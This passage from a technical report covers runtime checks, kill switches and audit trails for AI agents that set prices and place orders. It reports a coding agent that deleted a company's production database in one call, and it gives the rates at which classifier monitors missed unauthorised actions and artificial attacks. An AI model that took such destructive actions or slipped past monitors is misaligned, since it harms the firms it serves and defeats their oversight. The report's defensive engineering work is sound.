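### How long each check takes

Policy engines evaluate rules that a firm keeps separate from its other software. Two well-known ones are Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, and Open Policy Agent, which is open source. The table includes rough estimates for these engines, signatures and model calls because most measurements of agent systems cover the whole check rather than its separate parts.

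| Check | Time | Basis | Loop of a millisecond | Loop of a second | Loop of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | About 0.1 ms | Rough estimate | Once per session | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar or Open Policy Agent on the same machine, with simple rules | Usually under 1 ms | Rough estimate | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Faramesh: standardise, evaluate and record | 2.2 ms (median), 9.6 ms (95th percentile) | Measured by Fatmi | No | Yes | Yes |
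| Proof of Execution | About 2.7 ms added | Measured by Rhodes and Kang | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model as classifier | A few tenths of a second to several seconds | Rough estimate | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Human review | 30 seconds once a reviewer starts | Assumption | No | No | Yes, for a few actions |

Fatmi reports median times of 0.42 ms for standardising the request, 0.94 ms for evaluating the rules and 0.71 ms for recording the decision. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the gateway takes 1.1 ms to decide and 0.8 ms to seal the record, and preparing the record takes most of the remaining time. Recording therefore takes nearly as long as deciding in both systems, so a faster rule engine alone would not speed up the check much.

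The pricing agent's changes are 100 ms apart on average, which leaves ample time for a check of two or three milliseconds. A single Faramesh worker sustained 7,800 actions a minute, 13 times the agent's rate. But both tests ran on a single computer. If the retailer puts its enforcement point in a distant data centre, the network could add more delay than the check does.

Whether 2.7 ms matters also depends on the task. It lengthened Rhodes and Kang's simplest task by 66%, from 4.1 ms to 6.8 ms, but added only 4.4% to a batch of 50 parallel actions that took 61 ms without it. They expect the gateway to take longer as the number of rules grows.

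A slow check can keep up with a fast agent if many copies of it run in parallel. If a classifier takes one second per check, the pricing agent would need about ten copies running at once, and each price would go live a second late, which online shoppers would hardly notice. The expense might matter more, since at an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per call, the classifier would cost $864 a day.

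When an agent's loop takes a millisecond, the firm has to do less work in each check. It can verify the signature in advance, keep the limits in memory and write records in batches. Batching saves time, but a crash would lose the last batch and the evidence in it.

### Two agents, one budget

The reservation in step 6 prevents a fault that appears only when requests arrive together. Suppose the retailer runs two copies of the procurement agent on a shared weekly budget with $6,000 left, and each proposes an order for $5,000. The enforcement point handles both requests at the same time, but reads the balance and updates it in separate steps:

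| Time | Request from copy A | Request from copy B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Check reads $6,000 | | $6,000 |
| 1 ms | | Check reads $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 ms | Check allows $5,000 and writes $1,000 | | $1,000 |
| 3 ms | | Check allows $5,000 and writes $1,000 | $1,000 |

*Illustrative.*

The retailer has committed $10,000, which is $4,000 over budget, but its records show $1,000 left. Each decision looks correct on its own because $5,000 was less than the balance the check had read.

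With only a few orders an hour, two requests would seldom arrive within milliseconds of each other by chance, but copies of an agent tend to react to the same events. A supplier's brief sale could prompt two copies to order at once, and those orders are likely to be large.

**Atomic reservation** fixes the fault by making the comparison and the subtraction a single step that nothing can interrupt:

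**if balance ≥ order, then balance = balance − order; otherwise escalate**

Copy A's request reduces the balance to $1,000. The balance is then too low for copy B's request, which goes to a person. If the supplier rejects copy A's order, the enforcement point returns the $5,000 to the balance. If the supplier does not answer, the money should stay reserved until the retailer knows whether the order went through, because releasing it early could allow overspending again.

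Reservation adds some delay, because requests for one balance have to take turns. If each turn takes 2 ms, the balance can serve 500 requests a second, far more than either of the retailer's agents needs. The delay is more noticeable when agents run on different continents, because each reservation might take 100 ms or more to reach the balance and return. If the connection fails, the distant agent cannot order at all.

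**Splitting the budget in advance** avoids the waiting. Each copy gets $3,000 and tracks its own spending, so together they can never exceed $6,000, even if they lose contact with each other. But neither copy can place a $5,000 order, even though the $6,000 budget would cover it.

The amount of idle money grows with the number of agents. Suppose the retailer divides $40,000 equally among eight regional copies, giving each $5,000. Three of them need $8,000 each and the other five need $1,000 each. Total demand is $29,000, which is within the budget, but the three busy copies have to escalate $9,000 of orders while the other five leave $20,000 unused.

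A compromise is to keep one central balance and hand out small blocks from it. If each regional copy takes $1,000 at a time, it can place small orders immediately and has to contact the centre only when its block runs low or an order is too large. At most $8,000 can sit idle across the eight copies. Blocks should expire so that unspent money held by a crashed copy returns to the central balance.

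Atomic reservation is better for the procurement agent, because a delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter for an order, while unused budget can leave shelves empty. The pricing agent's limit of 600 changes a minute is easier to split. If the agent runs on six servers, each could have 100 changes a minute, and a server that ran out would wait only a few seconds.

Neither of the measured systems has a published test for this fault. Fatmi sent a million copies of the same request through 64 workers, and the action never ran twice. That helps when a connection fails and the agent resends an order, as long as each order has its own number so that a resend can be told apart from a deliberate repeat. But the two $5,000 orders are different requests, so a check for duplicates would let both through. Rhodes and Kang require actions on a shared resource to happen in order within one contract, their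 term for something close to a mandate. They leave open what happens when separate contracts draw on the same resource.

### Which systems have results

| System | What the test covered | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | One laptop, tested by its developer | 2.2 ms median for each decision | Different orders on one budget |
| Proof of Execution | One desktop computer, tested by its developer | About 2.7 ms added | Several machines, separate contracts on one budget |
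| AgentBound (2025) | Software that connects agents to tools | 0.6 ms added on average | Business limits such as budgets |
| AgentBound (Kaul and colleagues) | Nothing so far | None | Accuracy, violations that get through, delay |

Two unrelated systems share the name AgentBound. The one in *AgentBound* (2025) controls what Model Context Protocol servers, programs that give agents access to tools through a common standard, may do. *AgentBound* generated a list of the permissions needed by each of the 296 most popular servers. The developers who responded said 80.9% of the lists were correct without changes. This suggests software can draft many permissions for a person to correct, but the permissions cover a server's technical capabilities, such as what it can access, not how much it may spend.

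AgentBound, by Kaul and colleagues, is closer to what the retailer needs, but it is still a design. It uses verdicts from three separate sources: the agent's delegated authority, the owner's signed rules for its behaviour, and the receiving site's description of what the action does and whether it is reversible. A $9,000 order might be within the agent's authority and still go to a person because the supplier does not accept cancellations.

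Its treatment of long-running agents would also suit the retailer. The owner signs a long-term authority that cannot be used to act directly. At the start of each cycle, the system uses it to issue a short-lived authority tied to the latest rules. If a manager tightens a rule on Tuesday afternoon, the next cycle applies it without anyone having to authorise the agent again. Kaul and colleagues have defined how they will test the design, and Racioppi has done the same for Mandato, but neither has published results.

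Security results need more caution than timings. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and 10,000 to alter the records, and their validator rejected every one. They point out that it does so by construction, because it always rejects an action that lacks a gateway decision. The trials confirm that the software works as designed, but they do not rule out other kinds of attack.

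### A second model as judge

Fixed rules can enforce only limits that somebody has already written down. For actions that no rule describes well, a firm can use a second model to check whether the action is within what the principal authorised. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for such a check, which approves actions in Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. A classifier model decides whether to block any other action. Its fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags the action, a slower second stage reviews the same input with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot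 persuade it to make a bad decision.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for authority, but also the least certain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history.

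Anthropic later compared the classifier with people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

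Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits what He and colleagues found among overloaded code reviewers. The comparison is good evidence against assuming that a person's approval is a reliable check, but it is not evidence that the classifier can handle every kind of authority.

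Results are worse on harder cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it, and after improvements the classifier still missed 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises another stress test, which placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and found that the system failed to stop 81% of unauthorised actions. A second-hand summary is weak evidence for the exact figure, but closely matched cases are worth testing because a $9,900 order and a $10,100 order also look much alike.

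According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November the classifier was on by default in interactive sessions on every plan, but not in Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents. A retailer that built its agents with the toolkit would have to turn on the classifier or supply its own check.

### Fixed rules compared with model judges

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that fixed rules can already answer. They took 1,215 access requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, another authorisation system, and used the engines' decisions as the correct answers. Each model saw the rules, the request and the relevant facts.

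| Model | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests refused (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | Not the main error | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | Not the main error |

The best model wrongly approved only one request, from a user who owned a document and asked to view the folder containing it. Under the rules, owning a document gave no right to view its folder. A rule engine does not make this mistake, because its decisions depend only on the recorded permissions, not on what seems reasonable.

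The comparison's design favours rule engines because it treats their verdicts as the right answers. It doesn't measure performance on cases that the rules fail to cover. Still, if the retailer has written a price floor, using a model to apply it makes the check slower and introduces errors. Even 99.1% accuracy would mean about 7,800 wrong verdicts a day at the pricing agent's volume.

Adding a second model can help, but it has drawbacks. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve a request, this removed the one wrong approval but refused 171 more permitted requests. Two models can also make the same mistakes, which a later section discusses.

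A high number of blocked actions can also be misleading. In a separate test with written scenarios, the system blocked all 80 forbidden actions when Qwen3.5-9B had to give a structured explanation, but the model had refused only 22 of them. Its other 58 answers were in a format that the software could not read, so the system blocked those actions by default. The model also completed only 10 of 80 permitted actions. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into the right format, it still stopped every forbidden action and completed 71 of the permitted ones. A firm should therefore count unreadable verdicts separately from refusals, and always test a check on permitted actions too.

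The retailer can combine the two methods by applying its fixed rules first and using a model only for questions the rules don't settle, such as whether an unusual order fits its stated purpose. The model should be able to hold or refuse an action, but not approve one that a rule forbids.

### What false alarms cost at machine speed

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when an agent acts ten times a second. If a check wrongly flags 1% of the pricing agent's 864,000 daily changes, it creates 8,640 escalations a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 72 hours, or a full day's work for 12 people who each review for six hours. The 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for coding would still produce 3,456 escalations and about 29 hours of review.

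Real violations would be hard to find among them. Suppose one change in 10,000 is unauthorised, and the check misses 17% of those:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes | 71 | 15 | 86 |
| Authorised changes | 8,639 | 855,275 | 863,914 |

*Illustrative daily figures.*

Only 0.8% of the flagged changes are real violations, so a reviewer would see about 120 false alarms for each real violation. If reviewers caught violations only as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about ten of the 71 violations and approve the rest, which would undo most of what the classifier had achieved. Reviewers might do better than the testers because they know each change has been flagged, but they would also be reviewing far more than 50 requests a day.

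Claude Code avoids most of these escalations by returning a refusal to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to continue. It escalates to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. These limits suit a coding session, but at a 0.4% false alarm rate the pricing agent would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 changes, or a little over eight minutes. Retrying could also let the agent split an order, so the retailer should apply its cumulative limits to each new attempt.

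Thresholds designed for human activity cause similar trouble. The monitor in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) flags anyone who makes 60 or more requests a minute. During a stress test at about 250 requests a second, it flagged harmless traffic as abnormal. It would also flag the retailer's pricing agent all day, because the agent's normal speed exceeds the threshold.

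Even a perfect test result may not be enough. The same paper calculates that a check with no false alarms in 10,000 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.038%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the pricing agent, that would mean up to about 330 false alarms a day. The retailer would learn more by running a new check on several days of real price changes, without letting it block any, and counting how many it would have flagged.

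Sending fewer actions to the classifier, whose verdicts are uncertain, saves the most review time. If fixed rules settle 99% of price changes, the classifier examines only the other 1%, or 8,640 a day. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would wrongly escalate about 86 of them, which one person could review in 43 minutes.

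## Accumulated losses, detection delay and automatic stopping

Suppose a faulty data feed shows every rival holding a sale, and the pricing agent responds by cutting each product's price to the bottom of its free range. The kettle goes from $25.00 to $23.00. The enforcement point allows every change because each new price is permitted. If each change leads to one sale at $2 less than the retailer would otherwise have charged, the retailer loses $1,200 a minute, or $72,000 an hour (illustrative figures).

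The cumulative rules in an authority band catch some sequences like this by escalating an action when recent actions add up to too much. But if the agent is working from bad data, its next action will probably be as bad as the last one, so the firm also needs limits on totals that stop the agent altogether, without waiting for a person. If a manager takes five minutes to respond to an alert, the retailer loses another $6,000.

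### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

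Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still had obsolete code on it. A setting in the new orders switched that code on. The old code had counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved this counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

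Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. Over 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders to fill them, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it would have to buy back.

A check on individual orders would probably have missed the problem, because the fault was in the number of orders. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but that control did not apply to these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened. It also would not have blocked repeated orders at normal prices. A running total would have caught the repeated orders. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

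Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the obsolete code. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the risk monitor did not display limits or send automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The monitor was also not connected to order entry, so orders continued after the account passed its limit.

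If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit connected to the router could have stopped it in about one second. That limit might have been too low for normal trading, since the account also held positions from other sources, but even a limit 100 times higher would have stopped the router in less than two minutes. Staff watching the account could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from, and the router kept trading while they investigated.

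Knight's staff made the fault worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident. However, another trading group at the firm already had automatic shutdowns, triggered when certain strategies exceeded their loss limits.

The SEC also concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident. Such a check would have been cheaper than any automatic stop, but it doesn't guard against problems with other causes, as a limit on total positions does.

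### What trading rules require

Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under Rule 15c3-5, its market access rule, and it paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC (2013)). The rule dates from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). In the form that the SEC applied to Knight, it requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
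- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, whether individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

All of these controls must act before the order reaches the market, which Knight's risk monitor could not do. Brokers must also document their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

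The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires an emergency stop, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one algorithm and leave the others running.

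Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, so a kill function used after 45 minutes would have left Knight with all of its unwanted shares. The regulation therefore also requires checks before orders go out. Its section on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* includes price collars, which block orders outside set prices, and limits on the value and volume of an order and on the number of messages. The collars must apply both to each order and over a period of time.

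These EU requirements still applied in February 2026, when the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published non-binding guidance on them, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing followed a 2024 review, which found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices differed and were "not always robust".

Some of ESMA's advice would also suit a retailer. ESMA says a firm that rents an algorithm should be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. If the invented retailer rents its pricing agent, the stop should therefore be in the retailer's own enforcement point, not on a settings page that the vendor controls. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major untested change, and suggests retesting an algorithm after changes to its kill switch or alert thresholds.

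### What carries over to prices and purchase orders

The retailer can copy the main principle of connecting limits on totals to the component that lets actions through. The details are harder to copy because trading has three advantages that retail lacks.

Shares of the same class in a company are interchangeable and have a public price, so a broker can easily recognise a strange order. A strange price for a kettle is harder to recognise, because the price also depends on delivery terms, the kettle's age and the retailer's plans for the product line. Repeated orders are harder to interpret too. A second order for 150 kettles may be a duplicate, or the first 150 may have sold out.

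A broker's orders also leave through a few routers. A retailer may change what customers pay through its website, its app, an online marketplace or a discount code, and it may order stock through a supplier's portal or by email. The stop has to cover all these routes.

Finally, a broker can value its positions immediately from market prices, although Knight's monitor lagged when trading was heavy. The retailer may not know for months whether 400 extra kettles were a mistake, and it can't resell them within a minute. It has to use figures it has immediately, such as the total value of open purchase orders or the total discount given on sales in the past hour. An order's value usually overstates the possible loss because the retailer can still sell the goods, while the discount total can understate it because the reference price may be too low.

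Retailers have one advantage over exchange traders because they can often cancel an order before it ships, while executed trades are hard to reverse.

### Detecting a change with a cumulative-sum chart

A limit on losses stops an agent only after the losses have occurred. A sequential test, which updates the evidence for a change in behaviour after every action, may stop it earlier. One such test is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control.

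The chart keeps a running score. Each action the enforcement point refuses or escalates raises the score, and each action it allows lowers the score slightly, though never below zero. Software stops the agent when the score reaches a set level.

The two step sizes depend on which change the firm wants to detect. Suppose the enforcement point normally flags 1% of price changes, meaning that it refuses or escalates them, and the retailer wants to know quickly if this rises to 5%. A flagged change is then five times as likely during a fault as in normal operation, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61. An allowed change is slightly less likely during a fault (95% against 99%), which gives a logarithm of about −0.041. Using logarithms lets the chart add up the evidence from successive changes. Dividing both figures by 0.041 gives steps that are close to whole numbers:

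**after a flagged change, score = score + 39**

**after an allowed change, score = score − 1, or 0 if that would be negative**

In normal operation, there are about 99 allowed changes for each flagged one, so the score usually returns to zero. The next table shows a short run with the stop level set at 200, with one row for each flagged change.

| Flagged change | Allowed changes since the last one | Score before | Score after |
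|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | – | 0 | 39 |
| No. 61 | 59 | 0 | 39 |
| No. 72 | 10 | 29 | 68 |
| No. 78 | 5 | 63 | 102 |
| No. 94 | 15 | 87 | 126 |
| No. 97 | 2 | 124 | 163 |
| No. 106 | 8 | 155 | 194 |
| No. 110 | 3 | 191 | 230, stop |

*Illustrative.*

Change 1 was an isolated case, and the score returned to zero after it. From change 61, the enforcement point flagged seven of 50 changes, and the agent stopped after about five seconds. None of the seven would have been remarkable on its own.

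### False stops and delay

A low stop level catches faults sooner but also stops a healthy agent more often, because flagged changes sometimes come close together by chance. For ten changes a second, the averages would be roughly as follows:

| Stop level | Time between false stops | Delay if 2% are flagged | Delay if 5% are flagged | Delay if all are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 11 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
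| 200 | 7 hours | 5 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 320 | 44 days | 26 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

*Illustrative. Calculated on the assumption that flagged changes occur independently, with 1% flagged in normal operation.*

Raising the level from 200 to 320 makes false stops about 140 times rarer and adds 12 seconds to the delay in detecting the fault the chart was designed for. The delay grows more for milder faults. If the flagged share only doubles, to 2%, the same increase in level lengthens the delay from five minutes to 26.

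The choice between the two levels depends on the costs of late detection and false stops. As an illustration, suppose a fault occurs once every 200 days and makes every change wrong, losing $5 per change, or $50 a second. The higher level takes 12 seconds longer to detect the fault, which costs $600 per fault, or $3 a day. With the level at 200, the chart would stop a healthy agent about three times a day. If each restart takes 20 minutes and fast pricing earns the retailer $400 a day, those stops cost about $18 a day, so the higher level is better in this example.

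Real flagged changes are not independent, so false stops will probably be more frequent than in the table. For example, a rival's genuine sale could push hundreds of proposed prices outside their free ranges within seconds. The retailer should try the chart on several months of past changes before choosing a level. It could also keep separate scores for different product groups so that a sale on kettles doesn't stop the pricing of towels.

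The chart also needs an average of about 190 actions to detect a rise to 5% with the level at 200. The procurement agent places six orders an hour, so the same test would take almost 32 hours, by which time the retailer could have far too little stock or far too much.

The chart can detect only faults that affect what it counts. In the example that opened this section, every price was inside its band, so the enforcement point flagged nothing and the score would have stayed at zero. A chart of average discounts might have caught that fault, but it would miss faults that don't affect discounts.

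### Hard caps

A hard cap stops the agent when a total reaches a fixed amount, even if there is no evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the retailer allows at most $5,000 of discounts below reference prices in any rolling hour. The agent that moved every product to the bottom of its range would reach the cap after just over four minutes. The cap would stop it even if nobody had anticipated a false report of rivals' sales.

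A cap on purchase orders can be exact because the enforcement point reserves each order's value in advance. Losses from price cuts can overshoot the cap somewhat, because they occur when customers buy. The retailer could instead count the worst case by multiplying each price cut by the number of units in stock. Cutting $2 from the price of a kettle with 300 in stock would then use up $600 of the cap at once. This is safer, but it would stop the agent far too often if most of those kettles would take weeks to sell.

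High sales can trigger a cap even when the agent is working correctly. On Black Friday, an agent with no fault might reach $5,000 in discounts by early morning. A fixed cap high enough for Black Friday would give little protection for the rest of the year, so the cap should vary by date.

A fault that costs $4,900 an hour would never reach the $5,000 hourly cap but would cost $117,600 a day. A second cap of $20,000 a day would stop the agent after about four hours. The agent should also stay stopped until a person restarts it. If it resumed automatically every hour with a new $5,000 allowance, the hourly cap would permit $120,000 of losses a day.

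The chart and the cap work well together. If a fault cost $1,200 a minute and pushed 5% of changes outside their bands, a chart with its level set at 320 would stop the agent after about $620 in losses. If the chart missed the fault, the cap would still limit the loss to about $5,000. The cap matters more for the procurement agent, which acts too rarely for a chart to detect faults quickly.

### Buying time with reversible actions

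None of these totals could have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026. A coding agent deleted it with a single call, according to the company's founder in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. No manager could have intervened within nine seconds, and a chart that tracks repeated errors would have had none to count.

The damage depended on how the agent sent the deletion command. PocketOS hosted the database with Railway, a cloud company. A person who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered the data, after PocketOS had been down for more than 30 hours, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

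Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that volumes deleted through the programming interface would also be recoverable for 48 hours. An agent can still make the same mistake as fast as before, and the service may be down until somebody restores the volume. But the firm now has two days to notice the deletion before it loses the data permanently.

A later thread on Railway's support forum suggests that such a change can remain incomplete after it is announced. In June, whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, asked Railway to restore a project deleted from the command line. The reply was that such deletions were immediate and permanent, although Abdelwahab had written that all deletions now had the 48-hour delay. The new protection may not have covered whole projects, or the reply may have been out of date, but the thread does not show which.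 A firm that relies on an undo function should test it through the same route its agents use.

Holding an action can confuse people and software. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, saw that a volume was still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily do the same, so when a system holds an action, it should confirm that it has accepted the action and state when the action will become final. Delays also use resources. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user could not start a new service because a volume awaiting deletion still counted towards a storage limit.

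The invented retailer could make its price changes more reversible by releasing them in stages. Suppose the enforcement point puts 1% of changes live immediately and holds the rest for ten minutes. If every change is wrong and costs $5, the first stage loses $300, compared with $30,000 if all the changes had gone live (illustrative figures). The retailer should select products for the first stage, not customers, because charging people different prices for the same kettle creates legal and reputational problems.

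The 1% has to include products from many brands and suppliers, or it may miss a fault that affects only one of them. The retailer also needs a signal that arrives within ten minutes. A sudden fall in margins would show up in time, but a customer's complaint might not. Costs and rivals' prices can change during the wait, so the enforcement point should recheck each held price change before releasing it. A ten-minute delay would probably cost little on most days, given how slowly the retailers in Brown and MacKay's data responded to one another, but the retailer might want a faster route for matching a rival's brief sale.

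For purchase orders, the retailer can negotiate a right to cancel. Suppose suppliers agree that it may cancel any overnight order free of charge until 09:00. If the procurement agent places only bad orders for eight hours, at a loss of $2,000 each, a buyer who notices at 08:30 can avoid the whole $96,000 loss. If this happens one night in 200, the right to cancel is worth up to $480 a night (illustrative). It is worth nothing if the buyer starts work at 09:30. Suppliers may also refuse it for goods they make to order, so the agent should have less authority to buy those without approval.

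### Stopping without causing new harm

Stopping the pricing agent does not correct the prices it has already set. In the earlier example, the shop would go on selling kettles at $23.00 until somebody changed the price. A correct price can also become wrong while the agent is stopped. If the kettle's cost rises to $26.00 while its price stays at $25.00, the shop loses at least a dollar on each sale.

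Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one of its trading desks was still using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday. The SEC noted that Knight had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Any prices or stock figures that the retailer falls back on therefore need a date and a maximum age, just like the data in an authority band.

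Stopping the procurement agent can leave shelves empty. If the agent stops at 01:50 and a supplier's deadline for next-day delivery is 02:00, the retailer misses a day's delivery. With a margin of $6.80 on each kettle, 100 lost sales would cost $680 (illustrative figures). This potential loss is one reason to set a higher threshold for stopping that agent entirely, or to reduce its limits first.

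The EU regulation deals with the same problem in trading. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. They must have other arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and must test their plans every year. The retailer needs an equivalent plan for each agent, with a safe state that it can maintain until a person takes over:

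| | Pricing agent | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | All new price changes from the agent | All new orders from the agent |
| Undo | Restore the prices from before the fault | Cancel recent orders where the supplier still allows it |
| Keep running | A simple program that raises any price below its floor | A simple program that reorders essential products from a separate budget |
| Hand over to | The category manager | A buyer |

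*Illustrative.*

To restore the earlier prices, the retailer has to estimate when the fault began. A reasonable estimate is the last time the score on the cumulative-sum chart was zero, which in the run above was just before change 61. The retailer might go back somewhat further, since a fault can produce wrong prices before it produces any flagged ones. The restored prices should also meet the current floor, in case costs have risen since.

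The fallback programs should not depend on the agent's model or on the data feed that may have failed. The reordering program could, for example, use last week's average sales and buy only the 50 products that would be most costly to run out of. It will reorder less well than a working agent, but it needs to run for only a few hours, and a simple program is much easier to test.

A partial stop is often enough. If the agent is cutting prices too far, the enforcement point can refuse further cuts and still allow increases up to the reference price. If orders for one product group look wrong, it can stop only that group. The EU requirement to know which algorithm sent each order similarly supports narrower stops. A false alarm does less harm when the stop is narrower, so the retailer can react sooner. But when the cause is unknown, a full stop is safer because the fault may extend beyond the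 products where it first appeared.

The retailer can rehearse all of this on a quiet morning. It should trigger a stop during normal operation, measure how long the last change takes to go live, and check the restored prices against the records. It should also confirm that the staff on duty know who may restart the agent and what that person must check first. Knight's staff had to work out their response while the router was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

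## Audit trails that can be checked as fast as they are written

After a stop, the retailer has to work out which of the agent's actions went beyond its authority, and may have to convince a supplier or a court of the answer. Nobody can read 864,000 price changes a day, so the audit trail has to let a program repeat each decision and let an outsider confirm that nobody has changed the entries since.

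### What a record must contain

An ordinary log might contain the line "10:14 kettle price changed to $23.50". This is enough to find the change but not to judge it, because the verdict depended on the kettle's cost and the limits at 10:14, and both may be different by the afternoon. A full record of the same change could look like this:

| Field | Content (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,201,377 |
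| Time | 17 November 2026, 10:14:07.312 |
| Agent | Pricing agent, with its public key and model version |
| Mandate | Number 118, with a hash of its text |
| Action requested | Change the kettle's price from $25.00 to $23.50 |
| Band | Version 41, with a hash of its text |
| State read | Cost $18.20, loaded at 06:00; 412 changes in the past 60 seconds |
| Verdict | Allow: above the $20.02 floor and inside the free range |
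| Outcome | Price database confirmed $23.50 at 10:14:07.318 |

The enforcement point records its decision before it acts, so the outcome goes in a separate entry that refers back to the decision. As a result, the pricing agent produces about 1.7 million entries a day. The retailer also has to keep every old version of its bands and mandates. The hashes, explained below, show whether anybody has since edited version 41.

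*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a format that records the action the model proposed separately from the command the system ran. This would expose a fault that turned an approved $23.50 into $2.35. For an escalated action, the format also includes who approved it and what that person saw. This matters because a reviewer who saw only "match rival's sale" did not knowingly approve a price below cost.

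### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Software has to put each record in a standard form before hashing it, since even an extra space would change the hash.

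In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle to $23.50 | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Toaster to $31.00 | 7a1c | e05b |
| 3 | Towel to $9.80 | e05b | 48d2 |

*Illustrative, with hashes shortened to four characters.*

If somebody changes the toaster's price to $13.00, record 2's hash will no longer match e05b, the hash stored in record 3, and the mismatch will reveal the change.

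Someone who controls the whole log could also rewrite record 3 and everything after it so that all the hashes match again. To make such a rewrite detectable, the retailer has to give its latest hash regularly to an outside party, such as an auditor. A rewritten log would then not match the hash the auditor holds.

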